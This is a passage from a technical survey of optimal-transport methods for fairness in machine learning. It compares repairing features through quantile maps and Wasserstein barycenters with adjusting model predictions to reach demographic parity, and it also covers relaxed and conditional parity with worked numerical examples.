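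The map achieves independence because u is uniform between 0 and 1 in every group, whatever the group's original distribution, so G⁻¹(u) has distribution G in every group. It is the cheapest way to reach G because it never lets two people in a group swap order. If a < b and c < d, then

$$(a-d)^2+(b-c)^2-(a-c)^2-(b-d)^2=2(b-a)(d-c)>0,$$

so sending a to c and b to d always costs less than crossing over. Johndrow and Lum point out that the same map is cheapest when the cost is the plain distance, or any higher power of it. The choice between squared and unsquared distance therefore affects only which target is best.

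Their version of the map also works when S is a continuous quantity such as parental income, which a college might want to keep out of admissions. They fit a regression model for the distribution of X given S, so each person's quantile is estimated using data from people with similar values of S. Feldman and colleagues' version needs S to have a few categories with many people in each.

### Which target to use

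Three targets are in common use. Feldman and colleagues take the median of the groups' quantile functions, the barycenter takes their weighted mean, and Johndrow and Lum suggest the overall marginal, which is the distribution of the feature in the whole population:

$$G^{-1}_{\text{median}}(u)=\operatorname{median}_s F_s^{-1}(u),\qquad G^{-1}_{B}(u)=\sum_s\pi_sF_s^{-1}(u),\qquad G_{\text{overall}}(x)=\sum_s\pi_sF_s(x).$$

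The first two follow because, in one dimension, the squared Wasserstein distance is the squared gap between two quantile functions, averaged over u, so the best target can be found one quantile at a time. The mean of a set of numbers minimizes the total squared distance to them, and the median minimizes the total unsquared distance.

If three equally large groups have the same spread and means of 4, 5 and 9, the median target has a mean of 5. It leaves the middle group unchanged and moves people by 1.67 on average. The barycenter has a mean of 6 and moves people by 2 on average, but its mean squared movement is 4.67, compared with 5.67 for the median target, because the group at 9 moves a shorter distance. With two equally large groups, both targets lie halfway between them if the median of two numbers is taken to be their midpoint.

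When two groups differ in size, the barycenter lies closer to the larger one, so members of the smaller group move farther. If group 0 is a tenth of the population and the means are 4 and 5, its members move by 0.9 and everyone else by 0.1. Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Optimal Transport for Fairness*, use the midpoint whatever the group sizes, so that both groups move the same distance. In this example, the midpoint raises the distortion from 0.09 to 0.25.

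The overall marginal, by contrast, lets researchers who receive the repaired data see the true distribution of ages or incomes in the population, which may be useful in itself. In the example with equal groups and means of 4 and 5, this target raises the distortion only from 0.25 to 0.26. With two groups, it at most doubles the minimum distortion. One way to reach the overall marginal is to pick a group at random for each person, in proportion to group size, and move the person to their counterpart there (or leave them alone if it is their own group). This gives a distortion of exactly 2π₀π₁W₂²(μ₀, μ₁), which is twice the minimum.

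In *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), Del Barrio and colleagues justify the barycenter formally with a bound on how much accuracy the repair can lose. They prove that if the probability that Y = 1 changes by at most K per unit of movement in the features, the best model trained on repaired features has an error rate at most 2√2·K·√D higher than the best model that sees the original features and S. The barycenter minimizes this bound. But the bound is loose. With K = 0.1 and a distortion of D = 0.25, it allows 14 percentage points of extra error, so a different target could easily be more accurate on a given dataset.

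*Optimal Pre-Processing to Achieve Fairness and Its Relationship with Total Variation Barycenter* (2021) measures movement by total variation, which leads to a less common target. The total variation distance between two distributions is the smallest possible probability that the paired values differ, so this target minimises how many records change, regardless of how far they move. With groups of equal size and means of 4 and 5, changing 38% of group 1, or 19% of everybody, is enough, but those people's values must fall by 2.6 on average. This target seems to suit unordered categories, such as occupations, better than incomes or test scores.

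The choice of target hardly matters for many models. The repaired feature is always an increasing function of the same quantile u, so any target without ties puts people in the same order. Decision trees and random forests use only the order of the values to choose their splits, so they find the same splits under each of these targets. A linear model depends on the target, but Johndrow and Lum note that analysts usually transform their predictors before fitting, which would cancel the data publisher's choice. They consider it much more important to estimate the groups' distributions well.

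### Random draws for features with few values

The quantile map fails for a yes-or-no feature. In the home-ownership example, where 30% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 own a home, u is 1 for owners in both groups, but for non-owners it is 0.7 in group 0 and 0.5 in group 1, which reveals their group. Feldman and colleagues' procedure covers only features whose values can be ordered, and Johndrow and Lum describe it as limited to continuous ones.

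When many people share a value, that value covers a range of quantiles, and their solution is to draw each person's u uniformly from that range. In their example, a third of group 0 and two-thirds of group 1 have the value 1, and the target is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In group 1, the zeros cover the quantiles from 0 to 1/3 and the ones cover the rest, so a person with the value 1 draws a number between 1/3 and 1. A draw of 0.4 falls in the lower half of the target and changes the value to 0, while a draw of 0.6 leaves it at 1.

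| Group | Old value | Share of group | Chance that the new value is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

Half of each group ends up with the value 1, so the new feature is independent of S. One person in six changes value, and the correlation between the old and new features is 2/3. Johndrow and Lum prove that no other way of reaching this target moves the data less. The barycenter would reduce the distortion from 1/6 to 1/12, but it still needs random draws. It also gives a third of the people the value ½, which is hard to interpret if the feature is home ownership.

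One objection is that two people with identical records in the same group can get different values by chance. Johndrow and Lum reduce this effect by creating 50 repaired datasets and averaging each person's predictions over them. However, averaging weakens the guarantee, because an average over many draws depends on the person's original value and on S. Suppose a model predicts the new value in the example above. A person's average prediction then approaches the number in the last column of the table, which is 1/4 or 1 in group 0 and 0 or 3/4 in group 1. The averages have the same mean in both groups, but each value occurs in only one group and so identifies it. Residualised home ownership fails in the same way. The problem is probably milder with several features, some of which take many values, and in Johndrow and Lum's recidivism data the predictions were nearly identical by race.

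### Repairing several features in a chain

Applying the quantile map to each column separately gives only pairwise independence, and it would leave the earlier pair of coin flips unchanged.

Johndrow and Lum get joint independence by chaining. They repair the first feature given S, the second given S and the repaired first feature, and so on:

$$\tilde X_1=G_1^{-1}\big(F(X_1\mid S)\big),\qquad \tilde X_j=G_j^{-1}\big(F(X_j\mid S,\tilde X_1,\dots,\tilde X_{j-1})\big).$$

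Features with few values get random draws as before. Each new feature is independent of S and of all the repaired features before it, so the joint distribution is a product that does not contain s:

$$p(\tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_p\mid s)=\prod_j p(\tilde x_j).$$

In the recidivism data, they started with age, then moved to adult prior offences, the three juvenile counts and finally sex. For age, they could use the observed distribution in each racial group. They needed regression models that allow for many zeros for the counts, and a logistic regression for sex.

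The product formula also shows that, as a side effect, the repaired features are independent of each other, which changes what they mean. After chaining, a high repaired prior count means many prior offences compared with people of the same race and the same repaired age. The order of the features also matters, because the first keeps most of its meaning and later ones lose more.

Chaining can also distort data that need no repair. Suppose two features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, and together they are already independent of S. The minimum distortion is then zero, but chaining replaces the second feature with the part that the first doesn't predict, rescaled to the original spread, which gives a distortion of 0.8. For the two coin flips, it replaces the second flip with a new one, which gives a distortion of 0.5 when the minimum is 0.25. Johndrow and Lum acknowledge that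 the individual steps are optimal but the chain as a whole is not.

The side effect is avoidable, because joint independence from S doesn't require the features to be independent of each other. An analyst could use a target for each feature that depends on the features already repaired, such as its distribution among people in the whole population with similar values of those features. The joint distribution would still not depend on s, and the correlated pair would stay as it was. But the analyst would then have to estimate a second conditional distribution at every step.

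### Moving whole records at once

To reach the minimum distortion with several features, the repair has to move all of a record's columns together. Records with several columns have no natural order, so there are no quantiles to match, but Brenier's theorem provides a substitute for the quantile map. If a group's distribution has a density, the least-distorting coupling to any target sends each point to exactly one place, and this map is the gradient of a convex function. In one dimension, such a gradient is an increasing function, so the map is the quantile map. Unlike the quantile map and residualisation, the map for several features depends on their units.

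Real data consist of finitely many people, and then the cheapest coupling is the solution to a linear program. Let cᵢⱼ be the squared distance between person i in group 0 and person j in group 1, and let γᵢⱼ be the weight with which the program matches them:

$$\min_{\gamma\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}c_{ij}\gamma_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j\gamma_{ij}=\frac1{n_0},\qquad \sum_i\gamma_{ij}=\frac1{n_1}.$$

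Each matched pair then moves to the common point π₀xᵢ + π₁xⱼ. If the groups are the same size, the program has a solution that matches people one to one, and both members of a pair get the average of their records.

If the groups differ in size, some people have to be split into several weighted records. Del Barrio and colleagues give an example with four people of weight 1/4 in one group and seven of weight 1/7 in the other. The first of the four is matched with the first of the seven at weight 1/7 and with the second at the remaining 3/28, and so becomes two records with those weights. The solution has ten matched pairs, so the eleven people become twenty weighted records, and the ten in one group are identical to the ten in the other.

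An analyst can average each person's weighted copies into one record, but the two groups' distributions then no longer match. Del Barrio and colleagues compared the options on the Adult data, with gender as the protected attribute and five numerical features. They trained models on unrepaired data, applied them to 2,500 repaired test records and measured the disparate impact ratio, which equals 1 at parity.

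| Repair of the test records | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Each feature separately | 0.94 | 1.09 |
| Whole records, copies averaged | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| Whole records, split | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The perfect scores in the last row are guaranteed, because the linear program makes the two groups identical on the same 2,500 records that del Barrio and colleagues used to measure the ratio. The result confirms that splitting works as intended, but it provides little evidence about people outside the sample. The simpler repairs' results are more informative, since they came within about 10% of parity.

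Finding the barycenter of three or more groups takes more computation. The barycenter always exists, and it is unique if at least one group with positive weight has a density, as Montesuma explains in *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026). A standard method starts from a guess, computes the optimal transport map from the guess to each group, moves every point of the guess to the weighted average of its destinations, and repeats. Jason Altschuler and Enric Boix-Adserà proved that computing a barycenter is NP-hard in general, so researchers approximate it for large problems.

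These approximations can differ widely in how much dependence they remove. *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (2025) tests a new solver against four that use neural networks. On data about crime rates in American communities, the average predictions for the two racial groups differed by 0.212 before repair. Moving the features to the barycenter with the new solver cut the gap to 0.000. The other four solvers left gaps of 0.111, 0.129, 0.205 and 0.211, so two of them removed almost none of it. An analyst therefore can't rely on the theorem and has to measure the dependence that remains.

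### Estimating the maps

Even an exact solver works with a sample, and the resulting error is easy to calculate for one feature. Suppose an employer sets a cut-off on the repaired feature that should accept the top 10% of every group. If a group's quantiles come from 100 people, the true acceptance rate among its new members has a standard error of 3 percentage points. With 10,000 people, it is 0.3 points. Sampling error alone can easily leave a small group with an acceptance rate of 7% while a large one gets 10%, a ratio of 0.7. For barycenters of several features, *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* gives an error bound with a sampling term that shrinks with the square root of the number of people per group, so halving the term takes four times as much data. The term also depends on the number of features.

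Regression models need less data than separate estimates for each group, but they can be wrong in ways that more data won't fix. Johndrow and Lum therefore check each model by plotting the estimated quantiles u for each race, which are uniform in every group if the model is right. This check can miss an interaction that the analyst left out of the model, so they also measure the association between every pair of variables in the repaired data, including race, and find most of them close to zero. They advise against automating the process and recommend repeating the tests over time because the relations between features and race may change.

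Small subgroups are the hardest case. In a follow-up paper, *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware data Repair using Optimal Transport* (2024), Langbridge and colleagues propose setting a separate sample size for each subgroup. They keep adding labelled records to a subgroup until one more record barely changes its estimated distribution. If a subgroup makes up 5% of the population and needs 200 records, a simple random sample would have to include about 4,000 people, so recruiting directly from the subgroup requires far fewer people. The rule matters most when an analyst protects several attributes at once, because many subgroups are then tiny.

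### Repairing people who arrive later

A lender has to repair the records of applicants who weren't in the original data. This is simple with the quantile map, because the lender can look up any new value in the estimated distribution of the applicant's group, but the lender has to know the group. *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* (2023) notes this requirement of Feldman and colleagues' method, which uses the protected attribute in both the training and the test data.

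The linear program is less convenient because its solution covers only the people in it. Solving it again with the newcomers included takes time proportional to the cube of the total number of people, and may change repairs that the lender has already used for decisions. De Lara, González-Sanz and Loubes (2021), in *A Consistent Extension of Discrete Optimal Transport Maps for Machine Learning Applications*, extend the existing solution instead. They start from a one-to-one matching of two equally large samples, look for a convex function whose gradient agrees with the matching, and smooth that function. The result is a continuous map that sends each sampled person to their match and each new person to a weighted average of people in the target sample.

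De Lara and colleagues prove that this map converges to the true one as the samples grow, provided that the group's features have a positive density throughout a convex region, which excludes yes-or-no columns. Building the map takes about as long as the original matching, and mapping each new record then requires a small optimisation. Montesuma's neural network is an alternative for more than two groups. It learns a velocity for every point in feature space, and a new record follows these velocities from its group to the barycenter. The same trained network works for every choice of group weights.

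Langbridge and colleagues use a simpler method, which repairs each feature separately on a fixed grid of values. They estimate each group's distribution on the grid and compute the optimal coupling between that distribution and the barycenter. They then move each new value at random to one of the two nearest grid points, favoring the closer one, and from there to a destination drawn from the coupling. The random draw replaces splitting, so every person keeps a single record.

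They also tested how well such a repair carries over to new people, which the perfect scores for splitting did not measure. They measured dependence on S by a symmetrised Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the groups' distributions are the same. In simulated data, they learned the maps from 500 records and applied them to 5,000 others. The repair removed about 99% of the dependence in the records used for learning and about 94% in the new ones. For the Adult data, they learned maps for men and women separately within each of two education levels, using 10,000 records, and applied them to the other 35,222. The dependence of working hours on gender fell by 80% in the records used for learning and by 72% in the new ones. For age, it fell by 69% in the records used for learning but only 43% in the new ones.

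## The case for changing predictions instead of features

Feature repair protects against any model trained on the repaired data. A lender who uses a single model needs much less, because demographic parity is a condition on predictions. The lender can leave the records unchanged, train the most accurate model available and adjust only its predictions.

Suppose an employer wants to predict each worker's output Y from a test score and height. The workers fall into two equally large groups, whose scores are normal with means 4 and 5 and a standard deviation of 1. Height is scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and its mean differs by 2 between the groups, roughly the real difference between men and women. Score and height are independent within each group. Y is the score plus noise, so height is irrelevant.

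Optimal-transport repair moves everyone's score by half a point and everyone's height by one standard deviation, or about 7 centimetres. The total distortion is 1.25, of which height accounts for 1. The best prediction of Y is the score itself, so an employer who adjusts predictions only has to move each prediction by half a point, for a distortion of 0.25.

Changing the heights harms anyone who uses the file for something else, such as ordering safety harnesses, but it doesn't harm the prediction. A model trained on the repaired file would give height no weight and make the same predictions as the employer who adjusted the predictions directly.

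### The best prediction that satisfies parity

Two teams independently worked out the best adjustment for squared error: Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, and Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*. Write η(x, s) = E[Y | X = x, S = s] for the best prediction without any fairness requirement, and νₛ for the distribution of these predictions in group s. The argument has two steps:

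1. The error Y − η averages zero for any given X and S, so replacing η with another prediction g adds exactly the squared distance between them:

$$E(Y-g)^2=E(Y-\eta)^2+E(\eta-g)^2.$$

2. If g satisfies parity, its distribution is the same in every group. By the earlier argument for features, the way to achieve this with the least squared movement is to send each group's predictions to their barycenter ν_B by the quantile map.

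The best fair prediction and the squared error it adds are therefore

$$g^*(x,s)=\sum_t\pi_t\,F_t^{-1}\big(F_s(\eta(x,s))\big),\qquad E(Y-g^*)^2-E(Y-\eta)^2=\sum_s\pi_s\,W_2^2(\nu_s,\nu_B),$$

where Fₛ is now the cumulative distribution of the predictions in group s. (The formula for g* assumes that the predictions have a density in each group. Without one, Le Gouic and colleagues use random draws.) Movement now has a direct meaning. The distortion of features is only loosely related to lost accuracy, whereas the distortion of η is the lost accuracy. In the example above, parity adds 0.25 to the squared error.

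Chzhen and colleagues illustrate the formula with salaries. Suppose group 1 is 40% of the workforce, and one of its members has a market salary of $40,000. The person at the same rank in group 2 earns $50,000. Both should get 0.4 × 40,000 + 0.6 × 50,000 = $46,000. They point out that the pair now costs the employer $2,000 more. But the total payroll stays the same because group 2 has more members, so 40% of people gain $6,000 and 60% lose $4,000.

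The theorem also limits how accurate a model trained on repaired features can be. If the features X̃ are jointly independent of S, the model's prediction g(X̃) satisfies parity. It is also a function of X, S and perhaps some random draws, so the theorem applies to it. With known distributions, its expected squared error therefore can't be lower than that of the adjusted prediction g*.

Repairing features can be much less accurate than changing predictions if the features relate to the outcome differently in each group. Suppose X is standard normal in two equally large groups, and Y is X plus noise in group 0 and −X plus noise in group 1. X is already independent of S, so repair doesn't change it. A model trained on X without S finds no relationship and predicts the same value for everyone. The best predictions that use S are x in group 0 and −x in group 1. These have the same distribution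 in both groups, so they already satisfy parity, and their mean squared error is lower by 1. Real differences between groups are rarely this extreme, but the example shows that part of g*'s advantage comes from using S for each new person.

### Why one number is easier to repair

A prediction is a single number however many features the model uses, so the repair needs only the one-dimensional quantile map. Chzhen and colleagues turn this into a short procedure:

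1. Train any model on records with known outcomes.
2. Apply it to further records from each group, whose outcomes can be unknown. Add a tiny amount of random noise to break ties, then sort the predictions within each group.
3. For a new person, find the rank of their prediction in their own group, look up the prediction at that rank in every group, and take the average weighted by group size.

Sorting N predictions takes time proportional to N log N, compared with N cubed for matching whole records. Changing predictions also doesn't require modeling conditional distributions or choosing an order for the features. The hard statistical work is training the original model, which the employer would have to do anyway.

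Chzhen and colleagues prove a fairness guarantee that holds for any model and any data distribution. The largest difference between two groups' acceptance rates, over all possible cut-offs, has an expected value of at most 6/√(N + 1), where N is the number of records in step 2 from the smaller group. This bound is 6 percentage points with 10,000 records but 60 points with 100, which is too loose to be useful for a small group, though the actual gap is usually far smaller.

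They also tested the procedure on five datasets. The table shows the results for random forests, including the largest difference in acceptance rates on test data.

| Data and outcome | Squared error before | After | Largest difference before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US communities, violent crime | 0.020 | 0.033 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Law school, grades | 0.046 | 0.064 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Youth survey, grades | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
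| Portuguese schools, final grade | 3.59 | 4.18 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| University of Genoa, grades | 1.31 | 1.49 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The procedure removed most of the dependence in every case but raised squared error by 14% to 65%. Compared with an earlier method for fair random forests, it had about 12% more error on average and about 53% less remaining difference.

### Building the adjustment into training

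An engineer can also make the model learn fair predictions directly. Chiappa, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *A General Approach to Fairness with Optimal Transport*, add a transport penalty to the usual loss L:

$$\alpha L(\theta)+\beta\sum_s W\big(\hat\nu_s(\theta),\hat\nu_B\big).$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, W is the transport cost from group s's current predictions to their barycenter, and α and β set the balance between accuracy and parity. At each training step, the algorithm finds the optimal coupling, then changes θ to move coupled values closer together. An extra entropy term makes the coupling fast to compute. The penalty also works when a model outputs several numbers at once, where the quantile formula no longer applies.

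For a single output, the simple map applied afterwards did about as well as the penalty. On a youth survey with four groups, squared error was 1.210 without a fairness requirement, 1.374 with the map and 1.407 with the penalty. The map and the penalty left the same Wasserstein disparity. On law-school data, the penalty had slightly less error than the map (0.202 against 0.211) but left almost eight times the disparity. Both methods raised error on these data well above the 0.059 of the model without a fairness requirement.

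Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Optimal Transport of Classifiers to Fairness*, object that most methods rescale scores without considering how similar the people being scored are. The quantile map pairs people by rank, so it can match people with very different records. Buyl and De Bie's penalty measures how far scores would have to move between people to satisfy the fairness condition, and weights moves between people with dissimilar features more heavily. But their parity condition equalises only average scores, and the clearest gains they report are for a different criterion, equalised odds, which compares groups among people with the same outcome.

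Chzhen and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. If the original model ranks people wrongly within a group, the adjusted prediction keeps the wrong order.

### What repaired data offer in return

Adjusting predictions requires trusting whoever builds the model, because that person works with the raw features and usually with S as well. Johndrow and Lum repaired features so that developers would never see anyone's race. A repaired dataset can also be used for many tasks, whereas adjusting predictions requires a new map for every outcome.

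*Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) says that data-level methods work with any model and offer better privacy compliance. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) adds that other methods depend on specific models or procedures and so may generalise less well. That argument is weak against the quantile map, which also works with any model and has a guarantee that is equally general. The map's main limitation is that it covers only one prediction.

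Two predictions can each satisfy parity while a decision that uses both violates it. Suppose an employer has two adjusted scores for each applicant, one for expected sales and one for expected length of stay. Each score is standard normal in both groups, but the correlation between the scores is 0.8 in one group and 0 in the other. If the employer hires people who score above 1 on both, it hires 9.8% of the first group and 2.5% of the second. Combining the scores first and adjusting the result fixes this, but only if whoever makes the adjustment knows how the employer will combine them. Making the features jointly independent of the protected attribute would have prevented the problem, since both scores would be functions of the same repaired record.

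Repaired data have this advantage only if the features are repaired jointly, which is the hardest kind of repair to estimate and verify. Adjusting a prediction only requires comparing one curve per group.

Even joint repair may not hide S from the people who build the model. They need outcomes to train on, and Feldman and colleagues leave the outcomes unaltered. In the employer's file, the repaired score is X + 0.5 in group 0 and X − 0.5 in group 1, while Y is still X plus noise. Subtracting the repaired score from Y therefore leaves noise centred on −0.5 in group 0 and on 0.5 in group 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a builder who uses this difference to guess S is wrong 31% of the time, the same error rate as with the original score. If the standard deviation is 0.25, the error rate is 2.3%, so the builder can guess S more accurately from the repaired training file than from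 the original score.

This leak undermines the claim that builders cannot infer anybody's race from the training data. It does not affect parity for new applicants, because their outcomes are unknown when the model predicts them. A publisher could alter Y too, but the model would then learn to predict something other than the real outcome.

### Relaxed parity

Full parity can cost a lot of accuracy, so recent work allows some difference between the groups' predictions. With two groups, an identity in Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, makes these problems easy to compare. At each rank, let Δ* be the original gap between the two groups' predictions and Δ the gap after adjustment. The squared error that the adjustment adds is

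$$(\text{change in the weighted average})^2+\pi_0\pi_1(\Delta^*-\Delta)^2,$$

averaged over ranks. Changing the weighted average adds error without narrowing the gap, so the best solution leaves it alone. What remains is to decide how much of each gap to close.

Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, put a price λ on the remaining difference:

$$\min_f\;E(f-\eta)^2+\lambda\,\mathcal D(\nu_0^f,\nu_1^f),$$

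where ν₀ᶠ and ν₁ᶠ are the two groups' distributions of predictions under f. If 𝒟 is the squared Wasserstein distance and S is available, the identity gives the solution in one line:

$$\Delta=\frac{\pi_0\pi_1}{\pi_0\pi_1+\lambda}\,\Delta^*.$$

Every gap shrinks by the same factor. With equal groups and λ = 0.25, the factor is one half, so predictions of 4 and 5 become 4.25 and 4.75. This adds an error of 0.0625, a quarter of what full parity would add.

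This solution blends η and g*. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, had already found such a blend when limiting unfairness instead of penalizing it. They show that halving unfairness adds only about 8.6% as much error as removing it. But they measure unfairness as a squared distance, so halving it still leaves every gap at 71% of its original size.

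Generali Lince and colleagues also solve the problem with total variation as 𝒟, which counts how many predictions differ and ignores by how much. The optimal coupling then pairs predictions from the two groups, merging a pair completely if π₀π₁ times the squared gap is below λ and leaving it unchanged otherwise. With equal groups and λ = 0.16, gaps under 0.8 disappear and larger ones remain. They call the Wasserstein version egalitarian, because everyone moves a little, and the total-variation version sufficientarian, because it secures equality for as many people as it can. The second label seems too favorable, since the method does nothing for the people with the largest gaps.

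The experiments used 20,649 law-school records and data on 1,994 US communities, and compared methods that use S at prediction time with methods that don't. The Wasserstein versions achieved better trade-offs between accuracy and parity, even when parity was measured by total variation. In theory, the total-variation version cannot do worse on its own measure, so the result presumably comes from estimation error, but it is still a practical reason to prefer the Wasserstein penalty.

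Wang and colleagues limit the difference to at most ε instead of penalizing it. How they measure the difference determines which gaps close. Suppose two equally large groups have predictions, in thousands of dollars, that differ by 1 in the bottom third of ranks, 2 in the middle third and 6 in the top third. The table shows the best solutions for ε = 2.

| What the limit applies to | Remaining gaps | Added squared error |
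|---|---|---|
| Average gap (W₁) | 0, 1, 5 | 0.25 |
| Root-mean-square gap (W₂) | 0.54, 1.08, 3.25 | 0.72 |
| Largest gap (W∞) | 1, 2, 2 | 1.33 |
| Full parity | 0, 0, 0 | 3.42 |

The first rule subtracts the same amount from every gap, down to zero. It changes the predictions least, but it leaves most of the difference among the highest-paid people. The third caps the largest gaps and ignores the small ones. A tolerance of "2" therefore means little without a stated measure. Wang and colleagues tested the method on income data from California's 2018 American Community Survey. They note that meeting the limit on the sample used to set the adjustment does not guarantee meeting it for new people.

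A hospital that gives intensive monitoring to the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk has little reason to equalise predictions across groups for the other 90%. Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, require parity only above a threshold c, with the same share p of each group below it. Their solution gives people above rank p within their group the larger of c and the usual barycenter prediction, and gives everyone else the smaller of c and their original prediction.

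If the two groups are the same size and their scores have means of 4 and 5 and standard deviations of 1, the natural threshold for the top 10% is 5.78. Parity at that threshold alone adds about 0.03 to the error, compared with 0.25 for parity across the whole range. But everyone between about the 78th and 90th percentiles of the higher-scoring group gets exactly 5.78, so the hospital can no longer rank them.

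### Direct comparisons

Few studies directly compare feature repair with prediction adjustment. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* introduces a benchmarking framework, FairPrep, because data-level methods lacked standardised evaluation tools, but it is designed only for those methods. Chiappa and colleagues tested transport on both model inputs and outputs, but they used different datasets and fairness definitions for the two, so the results don't show which is better.

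Researchers have tried both feature repair and Chzhen and colleagues' procedure on data about crime in American communities, which is the closest we have to a common test. But the feature-repair results compare only the groups' average predictions, which can match even when acceptance rates differ widely, so we can't tell from them which method removes more of the disparity between groups.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a review of the field, states that changing the data can destroy legitimate predictive patterns and often lacks strong accuracy guarantees, while methods that intervene during training typically achieve the best trade-off. The criticism of changing the data fits the theory above. The claim about training does not hold for squared error when S is available, because g* is already the most accurate prediction that satisfies parity, so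 training can at best match it.

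## The case for removing only unjustified dependence

Most of the methods so far try to remove all dependence on S. Other researchers think this is often the wrong aim, because some of the dependence has a legitimate explanation. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. *Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) reports that the university admitted 44.3% of men and 34.6% of women, a ratio of 0.78. But women tended to apply to departments that accepted fewer people, and within departments there was a slight bias in favour of women. To equalise the overall rates, the departments would have had to favour women more strongly.

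Equalising the overall rates can also create unequal treatment that wasn't there before. Suppose a bank approves 70% of applicants with high incomes, 50% with medium incomes and 30% with low incomes, whatever their gender. If the women who apply have higher incomes than the men, the bank approves 60% of women and 40% of men. It can restore parity by adding 10 percentage points to every rate for men and subtracting 10 from every rate for women. The result is an example from Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*:

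| Income | Share of men | Share of women | Approval rate, same rule for both | Men's rate under parity | Women's rate under parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Low | 60% | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Overall | | | 40% of men, 60% of women | 50% | 50% |

If applicants with the same income are equally likely to repay, the bank now discriminates against women at every income level.

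### Objections to demographic parity

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave three examples in which parity holds but individuals fare badly:

- *Reduced utility.* In one group, the most talented students go into engineering and the less talented into finance. In the other group it is the other way round. An organisation that selects for economics, without knowing this, picks the wrong people from the first group, even if it picks equal shares of both.
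- *Self-fulfilling prophecy.* A firm deliberately selects unqualified members of a group, then uses their poor results to justify discrimination later. In a milder version, a firm interviews enough minority candidates to pass an audit but doesn't look for the best ones.
- *Subset targeting.* An advertiser shows an advert to equal shares of two groups, but chooses people who are likely to be interested from one group and people who are not from the other. The groups have an equal chance of seeing the advert but not of benefiting from it.

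The first example is mainly an objection to ignoring S. A predictor that uses S, such as the adjusted prediction g*, could learn that finance means something different in each group.

Dwork and colleagues propose instead that similar people should get similar decisions. This requires a distance d(x, y), from 0 to 1, that measures how much two people differ for the task at hand. If two applicants are at distance 0.1, their chances of acceptance can differ by at most 10 percentage points. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest parity gap a rule that meets this requirement can produce equals the transport distance between the groups, using d as the distance between people. Parity therefore follows if the groups are alike in the relevant respects.

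When the groups differ, Dwork and colleagues find problems both with and without parity. In their example, a minority makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of its members have low credit scores, compared with 10% of the majority. A lender that had to satisfy both parity and the similarity rule would have to show nearly everyone the same loan advert. Without parity, a hostile lender could show people with low scores an insulting advert, which would drive away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority. Dwork and colleagues' compromise keeps parity and still requires similar treatment of similar people within each group, but relaxes that requirement between groups.

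Johndrow and Lum answer these objections for criminal justice only. They think the first example is unlikely there because modellers mostly use well-established risk factors, and checking accuracy separately by race would expose the problem. The other two examples require a modeller acting in bad faith, and in Johndrow and Lum's workflow the modeller gets only data that are independent of race.

The unaltered outcomes in the training file can reveal S, which weakens this second answer. A hostile modeller could look for repaired feature values at which one group has bad outcomes and the other has good ones, and accept people with those values. But such values exist only if the features predict the outcome differently in each group, and checking accuracy by race would probably catch this too.

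Johndrow and Lum also respond to the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, who rejected parity for recidivism models in 2017. She assumed that re-arrest was a suitable outcome measure, which they deny. Reliable local figures on who commits crimes are hard to obtain, and different ways of estimating them often give opposite answers, so Johndrow and Lum consider it most reasonable to assume that average criminality doesn't depend on race. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) points out that parity is misleading where the groups' true rates differ.

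### Repair within levels of an accepted factor

Conditional repair is a middle course. The analyst names an accepted factor U, such as education, and requires the groups to match only among people with the same value of U:

$$\tilde X \perp S \mid U.$$

The analyst first splits the data by U, then applies the same method within each level, moving the groups to that level's own barycenter. Differences between the groups that come from U remain.

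Suppose two equally large groups differ only in their share of graduates, which is 25% in group 0 and 75% in group 1. In both groups, graduates average 6 on a skill score and everyone else averages 4, with the same distribution of scores at each education level. Conditional repair changes nothing, because the groups already match within each level. The overall group means are 4.5 and 5.5, so residualisation adds half a point to everyone in group 0 and subtracts half a point from everyone in group 1. Graduates then average 6.5 in group 0 and 5.5 in group 1.

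Conditional repair can change the data more than unconditional repair does. The bank's decisions under parity are already independent of gender, so unconditional repair would leave them unchanged, but conditional repair would have to close a 20-point gap at every income level.

Langbridge and colleagues justify conditioning by distinguishing two kinds of unfairness. Structural unfairness is a dependence between S and U, for example if white people are better educated on average. Model unfairness is a dependence between S and the features among people with the same U. They aim to repair only model unfairness. They also write that conditional independence is sufficient for statistical parity, but in general that is true only if U is independent of S. For example, the bank's original rule satisfies conditional parity but approves 60% of women and 40% of men.

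The repair of the Adult data, with college education as U, cut the dependence on gender by a factor of about four in the records used to learn the repair and about three in new records. It is designed to achieve only pairwise independence within each level of U. U had only two levels, so if college-educated men hold more doctorates than college-educated women, the repair removes that difference too, even though it is a difference in education.

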